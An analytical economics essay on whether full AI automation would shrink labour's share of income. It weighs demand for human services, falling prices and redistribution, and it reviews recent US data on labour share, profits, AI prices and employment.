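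*New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor and three co-authors, measures the creation of new work using the job titles that the US Census Bureau has listed since 1940. Most American workers now have job titles added after 1940, such as wind turbine technician. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, puts the share at six out of ten in his essay *What will be scarce?* The paper also found that new titles appeared more often where inventions helped workers produce more, and less often where inventions replaced them.

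Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs combine old basic tasks in new ways. A wind turbine technician climbs, reads instruments, finds faults and tightens bolts, all of which people did in 1940. Once machines can do every basic task, they can do a new job as soon as someone invents it. This doesn't contradict Acemoglu and Restrepo's own model, which Trammell lists among the standard models in which labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough.

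The evidence since 1940 comes from a period when machines lacked many human abilities. It is a good reason to expect new jobs for people as long as that remains true. Under full automation, people would get new jobs only if customers wanted a person to do them.

### Paying for a human being

Imas thinks customers would still want people to provide some goods and services. He uses the term "relational sector" for those whose value depends partly on the person who provides them, including teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts. Machines could still do part of the work in these jobs. An AI could do a doctor's paperwork and work out the diagnosis, but patients might pay extra for a doctor who explains it and comforts them.

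His argument relies on how spending changes as people get richer. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 percent do. Food became cheap and people could eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on other things. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) examines such shifts in 39 countries since the Second World War. According to Imas, it attributes over 75 percent of the change to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

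If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will in effect be richer, and Imas expects them to spend more on human services. The richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth in 2022, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Human services would also become more expensive relative to other things, because they would be harder to automate. Imas welcomes this, since the money customers pay for these services keeps people employed.

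He gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its work and ran its cafes with fewer people, then decided this was a mistake and hired more staff for each cafe. But cafe staff still do many things that machines can't, so the reversal doesn't show how much customers would pay for a human if a robot could do the job equally well.

An experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel tests this more directly. People bid real money for a physical art print. Each group was told whether a person or AI had made the print, and whether it was the only copy or one of many (500 in the version Imas described on Patel's podcast). Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent, but AI-made prints by only 21 percent. Imas concludes that people see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

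Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which doesn't fit the 21 percent in his essay. Both versions imply that people value a unique object more if a person made it. Such a preference would create a lot of work, because an artist can't satisfy it by printing more copies. But the percentages measure the effect of rarity, not how much of their income people would spend on human-made things if machines made everything else.

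Other experiments give mixed results. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people start reading an AI-written short story. Half believed the author was human. Those who knew it was AI rated the story lower, but they spent as much time reading it and were willing to pay just as much to finish it. Yet 40 percent of participants had said they would pay less for an AI story, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025). In experiments on visual art described by Columbia Business School, people valued human-made work more highly when they saw it beside AI art, but not when AI wasn't mentioned. People may care less about who wrote a story than about who made a picture on their wall, because anyone can copy a story.

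Restrepo's model rules out a lasting preference for humans, because he assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks who would insist on a human therapist if a machine were as good as the best in the world, always available and never tired. He may be right about most therapy. But if customers refused a machine however little it cost, and kept paying more for the human service as they got richer, wages in that service could grow along with the economy.

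Benzell mentioned a service of this kind, a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a first-born son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly families. Fradkin could imagine a virtual priest taking the coins, but Benzell replied that human rabbis would decide whether that counted. Such examples make it unlikely that labour's share will be exactly zero, but they don't show that it will be large. In his slides, Restrepo also doubts that art and sport could support many people. He thinks that even if everyone valued some form of art without limit, only a few stars would earn higher wages.

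### Competition from new machine-made goods

Trammell has worked out how much depends on the invention of new machine-made goods. Let *K* be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and *L* the quantity of human services. Let *N* be the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can give, which rises when people or AI systems invent new kinds. One of his formulas is

satisfaction = *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

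People divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each good adds the same satisfaction. Prices are therefore proportional to the satisfaction from the last unit of each good. In the table, human services stay at 1, while *K* and *N* both start at 10.

| Machine-made goods, compared with the start | Share of spending on human services if nobody invents new kinds of goods | Share if new kinds keep pace with quantity |
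|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 9% | 9% |
| 2 times | 12% | 5% |
| 5 times | 52% | 2% |
| 10 times | 99% | 1% |

Machine-made goods matter much more than human services in this example, since they can give 10 units of satisfaction at the start, while human services can never give more than 1. Even so, nearly all the spending in the middle column ends up going to human services.

Trammell thinks history suggests that as people get richer, they spend their money on new goods rather than on human performers. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors came up with cars and smartphones, and the share of spending on singers is still close to zero. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of the American economy today, and wages in that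 sector make up less than 0.6 percent.

He also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, whose data show that richer American households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods at any given time. Yet labour's share of income has fallen as the country has got richer, because inventors kept finding new uses for capital. So what rich people buy today is a poor guide to what everyone will buy once they are equally rich, because new goods will exist by then.

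Human services also take up the customer's time, which doesn't become more plentiful. Someone who spends an evening at a concert gives up other entertainment, which may become much better. Some passengers already prefer driverless taxis to human drivers. People who want to show off their wealth could buy famous companies instead of hiring servants, and Trammell expects those who buy companies to grow richer than the rest.

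Imas considers performers the wrong comparison. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He argues that craftsmen lost business to factories because most households were too poor to pay extra, and that this could change once ordinary goods are cheap. He claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labour's share will hold steady.

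But most of those 50 million people have jobs that machines can't yet do well, so we can't infer from the size of these sectors how many customers would still choose a human if machines could. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to settle this. He would ask customers how much more they would pay for a service if a person did one particular part of it. Trammell's forecast is also hard to test, because it concerns goods that don't exist yet.

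Even if Trammell is right that labour's share of income would fall, wages would not fall wherever output per worker grew fast enough to compensate. Imas limits his argument to rich countries, where people with rising incomes could buy more services provided by humans. He is more worried about poor countries, which have relied on making ordinary goods for rich ones.

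## The case that cheaper goods would prevent poverty

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that most people could become much better off even if wages collapsed, because people also receive income from investments, property, pensions and welfare payments. If machines produced enough, even a small share of the output could pay for a comfortable life. The three have a financial interest in this conclusion, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement.

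### Living without wages

If machines replaced workers, they would still make the goods that workers used to make, and owners could then add trillions of digital workers and robots. Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold rise in output a very conservative estimate. They write that if American tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

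Federal revenue is about $5 trillion a year. Ten times that would be about $50 trillion, enough to cover the payments, which would cost about $40 trillion. But the US public pension system gets most of its money from a tax on wages, so the government would first have to find something else to tax.

Their model for this future is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce, or about 16 for each working citizen, and the minimum pension is over $5,700 a month. After full automation, there could be thousands of robots for each person. But Qatar's citizens live well because their state owns a great deal of natural gas and shares the income with them. The migrants, who do most of the work, are not eligible for most of these benefits. People without wages would be in the citizens' position only if they owned the machines or their government taxed the owners and shared the money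 with them.

Barnett and colleagues also compare the end of work with the end of child labour. Farm families once needed the help of five-year-olds, and machines made the families rich enough to send the children to school instead. But those children lived on their parents' earnings, which were rising. If all wages collapsed, adults would need some other source of support.

They concede that people who own almost nothing might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They consider this risk quite small, at least for citizens of high-income democracies, because richer countries have spent a growing share of their income on welfare. But only about one person in six lives in a high-income country, and hardly any of the world's extremely poor people do, so this argument doesn't apply to the people most at risk.

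Wages could also fall before goods become abundant. In Korinek and Suh's example with a fixed amount of capital, wages fall by about 85 percent while output grows by only about a third. Output in their AGI scenarios eventually grows by 18 percent a year, but even at that rate a tenfold rise takes 14 years, and people would need an income in the meantime.

### What a price fall adds

A real wage is the amount of goods a wage can buy. If a worker earns $100 a day and a loaf of bread costs $5, the real wage is 20 loaves. If the wage falls to $10 and the price of a loaf falls to 25 cents, the worker can buy 40 loaves and is better off.

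Economists who predict falling wages have usually adjusted for prices already. When wages fall by 64 percent in Korinek and Suh's forecast, workers can buy 64 percent less. That figure already includes the effect of cheaper goods, so they can't offset the loss.

Korinek warns that technologists and economists often use different words for the same gain. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that the price of everything could halve every two years. An economist would call the same change growth of about 41 percent a year, because the same money would buy twice as much after two years. Adding that growth to the falling prices would count the gain twice, making people seem four times as rich after two years when they would be only twice as rich.

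Prices might not fall at all, because central banks in rich countries generally aim for inflation of about 2 percent a year and would try to offset a general fall. The gains would then appear as higher money incomes for whoever owned the machines. Whether or not prices fell, a person with no income could buy nothing.

If dollar prices did fall, people with cash savings or a pension fixed in dollars would gain, because each dollar would buy more. Debtors would lose, because the dollars they repay would be worth more. Many poor people are in debt, so falling prices could make some of them poorer.

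### What machines could and could not make cheaper

Machines could multiply clothes, furniture, medicines and software, but they can't make more land. Suppose a household spends half its money on goods that machines can multiply and half on goods tied to fixed resources, and the first kind becomes 90 percent cheaper. The cost of what the household used to buy then depends on the second kind:

| Price of goods tied to fixed resources | Cost of the household's old purchases |
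|---|---|
| Halves | Falls by 70% |
| Stays the same | Falls by 45% |
| Doubles | Rises by 5% |
| Triples | Rises by 55% |

Real households would do somewhat better than this, because they could buy less of whatever became expensive. But they would still need food and shelter, which take up a larger share of poor households' budgets.

Few goods belong entirely to one kind. The price of bread covers milling, baking and transport, which robots could make cheaper, and also the land that grew the wheat. The land would be the expensive part if data centre operators outbid farmers for it, as Barnett fears.

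Robots could also make houses cheap to build. The land is often the expensive part. Empty land is plentiful, and pasture in Montana is cheap, but homes near good hospitals, beautiful coasts or a person's family are scarce. People without jobs would no longer need to live near employers, so rents might fall in some cities and rise in places where people enjoy living.

Sunlight provides plentiful energy, but electricity is scarce because power stations and grids take years to build. For some time, households would have to compete with data centres for electricity.

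### What AI has done to prices so far

AI itself is quickly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model that could answer 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

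Prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given level, at 66 percent a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. In a comment on the article, Nils Lehr objected that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen faster than costs.

Other measures show smaller declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of the same performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but note that much of the progress on tests came from using costlier models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the ability-adjusted prices of all models on sale, not just the cheapest. The price per token, the small unit of text by which companies charge, fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but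 did not fall in the last six months of that period.

Buyers care more about the cost of a finished task than the cost of a token, and a model that reasons at length uses many tokens per task. Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted cost per task. That result doesn't contradict Epoch AI's figure, because Zhu had data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest.

Even a 13-fold fall in the price of AI would not reduce poverty by itself. Most poor households spend little on AI, so they would benefit mainly if companies used it to make food, housing and medicine cheaper. Cheap AI also limits what people can charge for the same work.

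So far, AI has made many consumer goods more expensive, because data centres compete with other buyers for chips, electricity and equipment. Four large technology companies expected to invest $720 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, according to *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026). Economists at JPMorgan Chase estimated that some memory chips would cost up to five times as much by the end of 2026 as in 2024. Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent. An economist at Barclays told CNN that household electricity prices in the United States rose about twice as fast in 2025 as in earlier years, and she blamed data centres for much of this.

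The effect on the overall cost of living is small. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI added about 0.3 percentage points to one main measure of American inflation over a year and 0.1 points to another, according to Fortune (2026). Both measures exclude food and energy, so they leave out the direct effect on electricity bills. Fortune also reported that, by the investment firm Stifel's calculation, the prices of technology goods rose faster than wages in 2026 for the first time in 65 years.

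According to a paper described in the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Research Spotlight*, prices in the industries that use AI most rose about 2 percent a year more slowly than those in other industries in 2022 and 2023. The researchers don't claim that AI was the cause, and generative AI had barely reached most companies by then.

Officials at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, expect AI to lower prices eventually. Vice chair Philip Jefferson said in November 2026 that this would happen only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Lisa Cook, another governor, expects a modest effect within a few years (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*).

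The technology sector makes up about 15 percent of American output but only 7 percent of consumption, the economist Cristina Arellano notes in the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). She uses these figures to explain why growth in the sector may have little effect on interest rates, but they also mean that if all technology goods became free, the average household would save only about 7 percent of its spending. Larger savings would have to come from using AI and robots in the rest of the economy.

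### How much growth the poorer half would need

If all income came from capital, everyone earned the same return and nobody redistributed anything, each group's share of income would equal its share of wealth. By the World Inequality Lab's figures, the poorer half of the world's adults would then receive 2 percent of income, instead of the 8 percent they receive now. If population stayed the same, world output would have to quadruple for them to have as much on average as they do now.

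At 10 percent growth a year, output quadruples in about 15 years. Average income rose sixteenfold over the past 225 years, a pace at which quadrupling takes about 112 years.

The required growth is much smaller if wages don't disappear completely. If capital receives 30 percent of the world's income today, and the poorer half get 2 percent of that, they must get about 10.6 percent of all wages. If those two percentages stayed the same while capital's share rose, the results would be:

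| Capital's share of income | Poorer half's share of income | Growth in output they need to break even | Years at 10% growth | Years at the pace since 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (today) | 8% | none | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.3 times | 3 | 20 |
| 70% | 4.6% | 1.75 times | 6 | 45 |
| 90% | 2.9% | 2.8 times | 11 | 84 |
| 100% | 2% | 4 times | 15 | 112 |

This partly supports the optimists. If full automation brought growth of 10 percent or more, the average member of the poorer half would catch up with today's income within a generation, even without redistribution, and would then keep getting richer.

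But the wait for that growth could be terrible. Adults in the poorer half now earn about $5,100 a year on average. If that fell to a quarter, they would have about $3.50 a day, barely above the World Bank's extreme poverty line, and many of them also have children to feed. Their assets are worth about 15 months of their present income. If they sold them to buy food, they would have no capital left when the growth came.

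The calculation also assumes that the poorer half keep their 2 percent of the world's wealth, but people living on $3.50 a day can't save as large a share of their income as richer owners do. If the poorer half earned only half the average return, their share of income would be about 1 percent, and output would have to grow eightfold, which would take 22 years at 10 percent annual growth.

No matter how fast average income grew, a person who owned nothing and received no help would still get nothing. That person would need a gift, a public payment or a share of the capital, and growth would make such help much cheaper to provide.

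### Whether relative position matters once everyone has enough

Suppose everyone got enough food, housing and medicine, while a few owners became millions of times richer. Poverty would be over by an absolute standard, but many people would still be poor by a relative standard, which compares them with others in their society. The European Union, for example, counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 percent of their country's median.

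Adam Smith gave an early argument for a relative standard of poverty in 1776, when he wrote that a linen shirt was not strictly necessary for life, but that a day labourer in Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without one. A smartphone is similar now, because many banks, employers and government offices expect people to have one.

Research on happiness offers some support to each side. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans had not become happier on average as the country grew richer. One explanation is that people compare themselves with others, so a rise in everyone's income leaves them no happier. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and that each doubling of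 income went with roughly the same gain in satisfaction.

If Stevenson and Wolfers are right, going from $3 to $6 a day adds as much satisfaction as going from $30,000 to $60,000 a year. A tenfold rise in everyone's income would then be very good for the poor, however rich the owners became. But their evidence compares different people and countries, so part of the difference in satisfaction may come from things that accompany income, such as health and good government.

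Comparisons with other people matter to some extent. Erzo Luttmer found in 2005 that Americans with richer neighbours reported being less happy than others with the same income. In an experiment published in 2012, David Card and three colleagues told some employees of the University of California about a website that listed their co-workers' salaries. Those paid less than the typical worker in their unit became less satisfied with their jobs, while those paid more were no more satisfied. But people in these studies compared themselves with neighbours and colleagues, so envy might matter less than the results suggest if almost everyone lived on similar payments and the owners were far away.

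Korinek imagines telling people in 1800 that their descendants would be 20 times richer. They would have found it hard to believe, yet many people today don't feel they live in abundance. He thinks people's income relative to prices is still what matters.

Relative income also matters even without envy, because people have to outbid each other for things that machines can't make more of. Suppose a poor family's income rises tenfold, a rich family's rises a hundredfold, and both want the same house by the sea. The poor family can now buy ten times as much of anything whose price hasn't changed, but it is less likely to get the house, because the rich family can bid up to a hundred times as much as before.

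## What the evidence so far shows about labour's share

American employees are receiving their smallest share of the country's income on record. In the third quarter of 2026, their pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total that workers, companies and owners earn from production in the country, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Employees are on track to receive less than half of that income over 2026 as a whole, for the first time since records began in 1929.

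The pessimistic models predict that labour's share will fall, but it began falling long before generative AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that workers received between 60 and 65 percent of income after the Second World War, and that their share started to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). The share had been so steady that John Maynard Keynes called it "a bit of a miracle", according to the newsletter Platypus Economics.

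In the best-known official series, which covers businesses outside farming, labour's share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so generative AI can account for at most about 4 of the 13 points lost since 1960.

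Labour's share probably fell again in the third quarter of 2026. The share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. Unit labour costs fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). If prices rose at an annual rate of 3 percent, the share dropped to about 52.3 percent.

In eleven industrialised countries other than the United States, mostly European, labour's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, according to *Resolving the automation paradox*. Companies in those countries could buy much the same computers and robots as American companies, so technology alone is unlikely to explain the American fall. Worldwide, labour's share was about 52 percent in 2024, 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004, according to the International Labour Organization.

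The counterpart of labour's falling share is a boom in profits. American corporate earnings grew 23 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the economy grew 6 percent before adjusting for inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). The rise in earnings was therefore equal to about 44 percent of the rise in GDP. The economist Dean Baker lists how much profits grew by industry between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026 (Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*):

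| Industry | Growth in profits |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
| Computers and electronics | 303% |
| Chemicals, largely drugs | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
| Food processing | 47.5% |
| For comparison: the whole economy's output, in current dollars | 53.5% |

Demand for AI chips must explain some of the second row. But oil and drug companies did as well or better, and it is very unlikely that they did so by replacing workers with AI.

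### Disputes about the accounts

Labour's share can fall in the official figures without anyone losing pay. The 49.6 percent figure includes only employees' pay, so all the earnings of self-employed plumbers and shopkeepers count as non-labour income. The Bureau's series adds an estimate for the labour of the self-employed, which is one reason it is higher.

Depreciation has a larger effect on measures of labour's share as companies buy equipment that wears out quickly. Suppose a company's output is worth $100, of which $60 goes to wages and $15 to replacing old equipment. Labour's gross share is 60 percent, and its net share, measured after subtracting replacement costs, is 71 percent. If the company switches to short-lived AI chips, it might pay $57 in wages and $20 for replacements. The gross share, which headline figures use, then falls to 57 percent, but the net share is still 71 percent.

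Intangible assets have a similar effect. American statisticians used to treat research and software as running costs and now treat them as investment. Suppose a company earns $100 after paying its suppliers and spends $70 on staff, including $10 on its own researchers. Statisticians used to count its output as $100, so labour's share was 70 percent. They now count the research as an extra $10 of output, which lowers labour's share to 64 percent although nobody's pay has changed. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, attributed the whole long-run decline in the United States to this change. Training an AI model is also research, so the AI boom will lower the measured share in the same way.

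Rognlie attributed much of the rise in capital's share to housing, but housing can't explain much of the fall in labour's share in the Bureau's series, because that series leaves out owner-occupied homes.

Taxes on production, such as tariffs, also reduce labour's share, since they are part of the price of output but go to the government. The data company Haver Analytics excludes them and finds that labour's share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022. With figures up to early 2026, the company wrote that the further decline many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet". American tariffs rose sharply in 2025, so they may account for part of the recent record lows.

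By contrast, one error in American statistics makes labour's share look too high. The statistics miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States by designing AI chips there and having them made abroad. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that this has understated GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Most of the missing income belongs to shareholders, so counting it would lower labour's share further.

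These corrections change the size and timing of the decline, but few economists think they remove it. Before 2000, labour's share usually rose when unemployment was low, because workers could bargain for higher pay. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economics blogger econjared points out that the share has recently fallen despite low unemployment, and thinks this would matter even after adjusting for measurement errors.

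### How easily capital has replaced labour

Owners' share of income rises as they accumulate capital only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, and most estimates are lower. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 and concluded that the long-run elasticity for the whole economy is between 0.45 and 0.87.

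*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, reviews 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two weaknesses of method. Publication bias raises the average because researchers tend to discard estimates that fall below zero by chance, since a negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but tend to publish those that are too high by chance.

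Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour vary mainly because researchers make different assumptions about technical progress, as Knoblach and colleagues show. If capital per worker doubles over 30 years and labour's share stays the same, the elasticity could be 1. It could also be 0.5, if technical progress made each worker twice as effective, so that capital grew no faster than the effective supply of labour. Data for the whole economy fit both explanations equally well.

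Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval avoided part of this problem in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021) by using records of individual American factories. They compared factories in high-wage and low-wage areas to see how much more machinery firms use per worker where labour is expensive. They also accounted for customers switching to factories that use more machines when rising wages make labour-intensive products more expensive. The two effects together gave an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval concluded that accumulation could not have caused the fall in labour's share in manufacturing, which leaves changes in technology as the more likely cause.

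This evidence counts against Piketty's mechanism, at least for the past. We can learn much less from it about automation, because the elasticities in these reviews describe how firms respond to prices when their machines' abilities don't change. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages collapsed even though the elasticity between tasks was only 0.2.

### Estimates for AI, and whether old ones still apply

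The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland published one of the first estimates for AI itself in September 2026. In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) treat AI chips as a separate kind of capital. They compared the prices of chips with different speeds, memory and power use, and found that chips of a given quality became 97 percent cheaper between 2013 and 2024. Adjusted for quality, the US stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, but it was still worth less than 5 percent as much as the country's buildings and other structures.

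Luduvice and Pinheiro estimated how easily AI replaces skilled workers and their equipment, taken together. They found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.89. Since this is below 1, cheaper AI should slightly raise the share of spending that goes to skilled workers and their equipment. They conclude that the data lend little support to the idea that AI is broadly replacing skilled labour.

There are several reasons to be careful with this result. The AI data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own. The estimated version of the model lets AI interact only with the skilled bundle, so it gives no separate estimate for unskilled workers. In one simulation, making production rely twice as much on AI lowers output by 1.9 percent, because the economy has so little AI capital. Real firms would not adopt a method that made them less productive, and in Korinek and Suh's model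 firms hand a task to machines only when that is cheaper.

Spending on AI also doesn't fit a fixed elasticity of 0.89. At that elasticity, a 97 percent fall in price would by itself have reduced spending on AI by about a third relative to spending on the bundle. Instead, spending has risen sharply, with investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reaching 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. Something besides the price must have changed, most likely the number of tasks that AI can do or that companies expect it to do soon.

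The elasticity can vary because it also depends on the mix of industries and on institutions, as Knoblach and Stoeckl explain in their survey *What Determines The Elasticity Of Substitution Between Capital And Labor?* If union contracts stopped firms from replacing staff with machines, for example, the measured elasticity would be low however capable the machines were.

Forecasts that rely on past estimates may not hold for AI that can do whole jobs. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), AI lowers wages only if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, passes a threshold well above the standard estimates. This is reassuring about AI that resembles earlier machines. But a machine that could do a whole job would be close to a perfect substitute for the worker, and nobody has data from an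 economy full of such machines.

### Can average pay rise while the share falls?

Workers used to receive roughly 62 cents of each dollar of American income and now receive about 54. Their average pay still rises if income per worker grows by more than 15 percent, which takes 25 years at a growth rate of 0.6 percent a year.

David Autor and B. N. Kausik go further in *Resolving the automation paradox*, arguing that the technologies that reduced labour's share raised output so much that workers gained on balance. They attribute about 16 percent of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. They estimate that a further 1 percent fall in the share, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent, would raise the average wage by 2.4 percent. This would require output per hour to rise by about 3.4 percent.

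The estimate is fragile. When the elasticity is close to 1, as they find for the United States, their formula is approximately

percentage rise in wages from a 1 percent fall in labour's share = (labour's share × ln *k*) − 1

where *k* is capital per hour worked and ln is the natural logarithm. With a share of 0.6 and $290 of capital per hour, this gives the published 2.4. But if we measure work in minutes instead of hours, *k* falls to $4.83, and the formula gives about −0.05. The same economy now shows no gain from a falling share. As with Korinek and Suh's forecast, the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of what to hold fixed.

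Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. If labour's share fell because companies gained the power to charge more or pay less, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too. Profits have risen across so many unrelated industries that growing market power is a serious possibility.

Productivity grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. But hourly pay and benefits, adjusted for consumer prices, fell 0.1 percent in the year to the second quarter, and fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in that quarter alone. Inflation can cause a bad year for pay even without AI, so this is weak evidence about the longer run.

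### Jobs

American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment was only 4.0 percent. Few people are losing jobs or finding new ones. International Business Times reported that new claims for unemployment benefits had dropped to their lowest level in decades, and Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) had already noted in February that job openings were scarce and wage growth had slowed.

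National totals reflect interest rates, tariffs and immigration as well as AI, so they can't isolate AI's effects, though they can rule out very large ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That period runs to 2030, and there is no sign of such unemployment yet.

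The AI investment boom has also created less work at home than its size suggests, because foreign factories make most of the machines. Net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion, up from about $50 billion a year until 2023, according to Fortune (2026).

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute this to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs and name AI as a possible cause.

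That comparison combines all causes of the shortfall. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies used it for much. The Federal Reserve had also just raised interest rates from near zero to almost 5 percent, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring spree.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with about 1.7 million layoffs nationwide in an ordinary month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since it sounds better than falling sales, but the count also excludes people whom companies never hired. Goldman also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above trend, though many of these will end when construction finishes.

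Studies that compare occupations come closer to isolating AI's effect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records and found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. They controlled for shocks that hit a whole company, so a struggling firm that cut jobs for young programmers and young cleaners alike would not distort the result.

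A 13 percent relative decline could mean that exposed jobs fell by 13 percent while others held steady, or that exposed jobs held steady while others grew by 15 percent. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from an unrelated slump in a single occupation. Programming, for example, is highly exposed to AI, but it was also the occupation in which companies had hired too many people.

Other study designs give more encouraging results. Aghion and colleagues (2025), whose work Luduvice and Pinheiro summarise, found that firms that adopt AI employ more people, even in occupations that AI is thought to threaten. But growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and adopters may take customers from rivals that then cut jobs. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official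 records of their pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1 percent.

AI may take over tasks well before it affects anyone's employment record. One in five American workers in an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 people said AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. If employers respond by hiring fewer beginners, the effect would appear first among young people, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. Their finding is the best evidence so far that AI is replacing labour, but it concerns a small part of the workforce.

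The mild effect so far doesn't rule out a later collapse in labour's share. In Korinek and Suh's example, labour loses most of its share only when few tasks are left for people.

### Who owns the new AI wealth

Labour's share measures income, so it leaves out the rise in the value of AI companies. Investors pay high prices for those companies because they expect large profits later, though many of them still lose money. Wealth may therefore become concentrated years before capital's share of income reflects it.

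Nvidia, the largest winner, is a public company, so anyone can buy its shares. When it became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025, its founder, Jensen Huang, owned about 3.5 percent, worth roughly $175 billion. A saver with $10,000 in a fund that tracked the 500 largest American companies then held about $800 of Nvidia.

OpenAI was private when it reorganised in the same month, at a valuation of $500 billion. A charitable foundation received 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Ordinary savers could own part of it only indirectly, for example through Microsoft shares.

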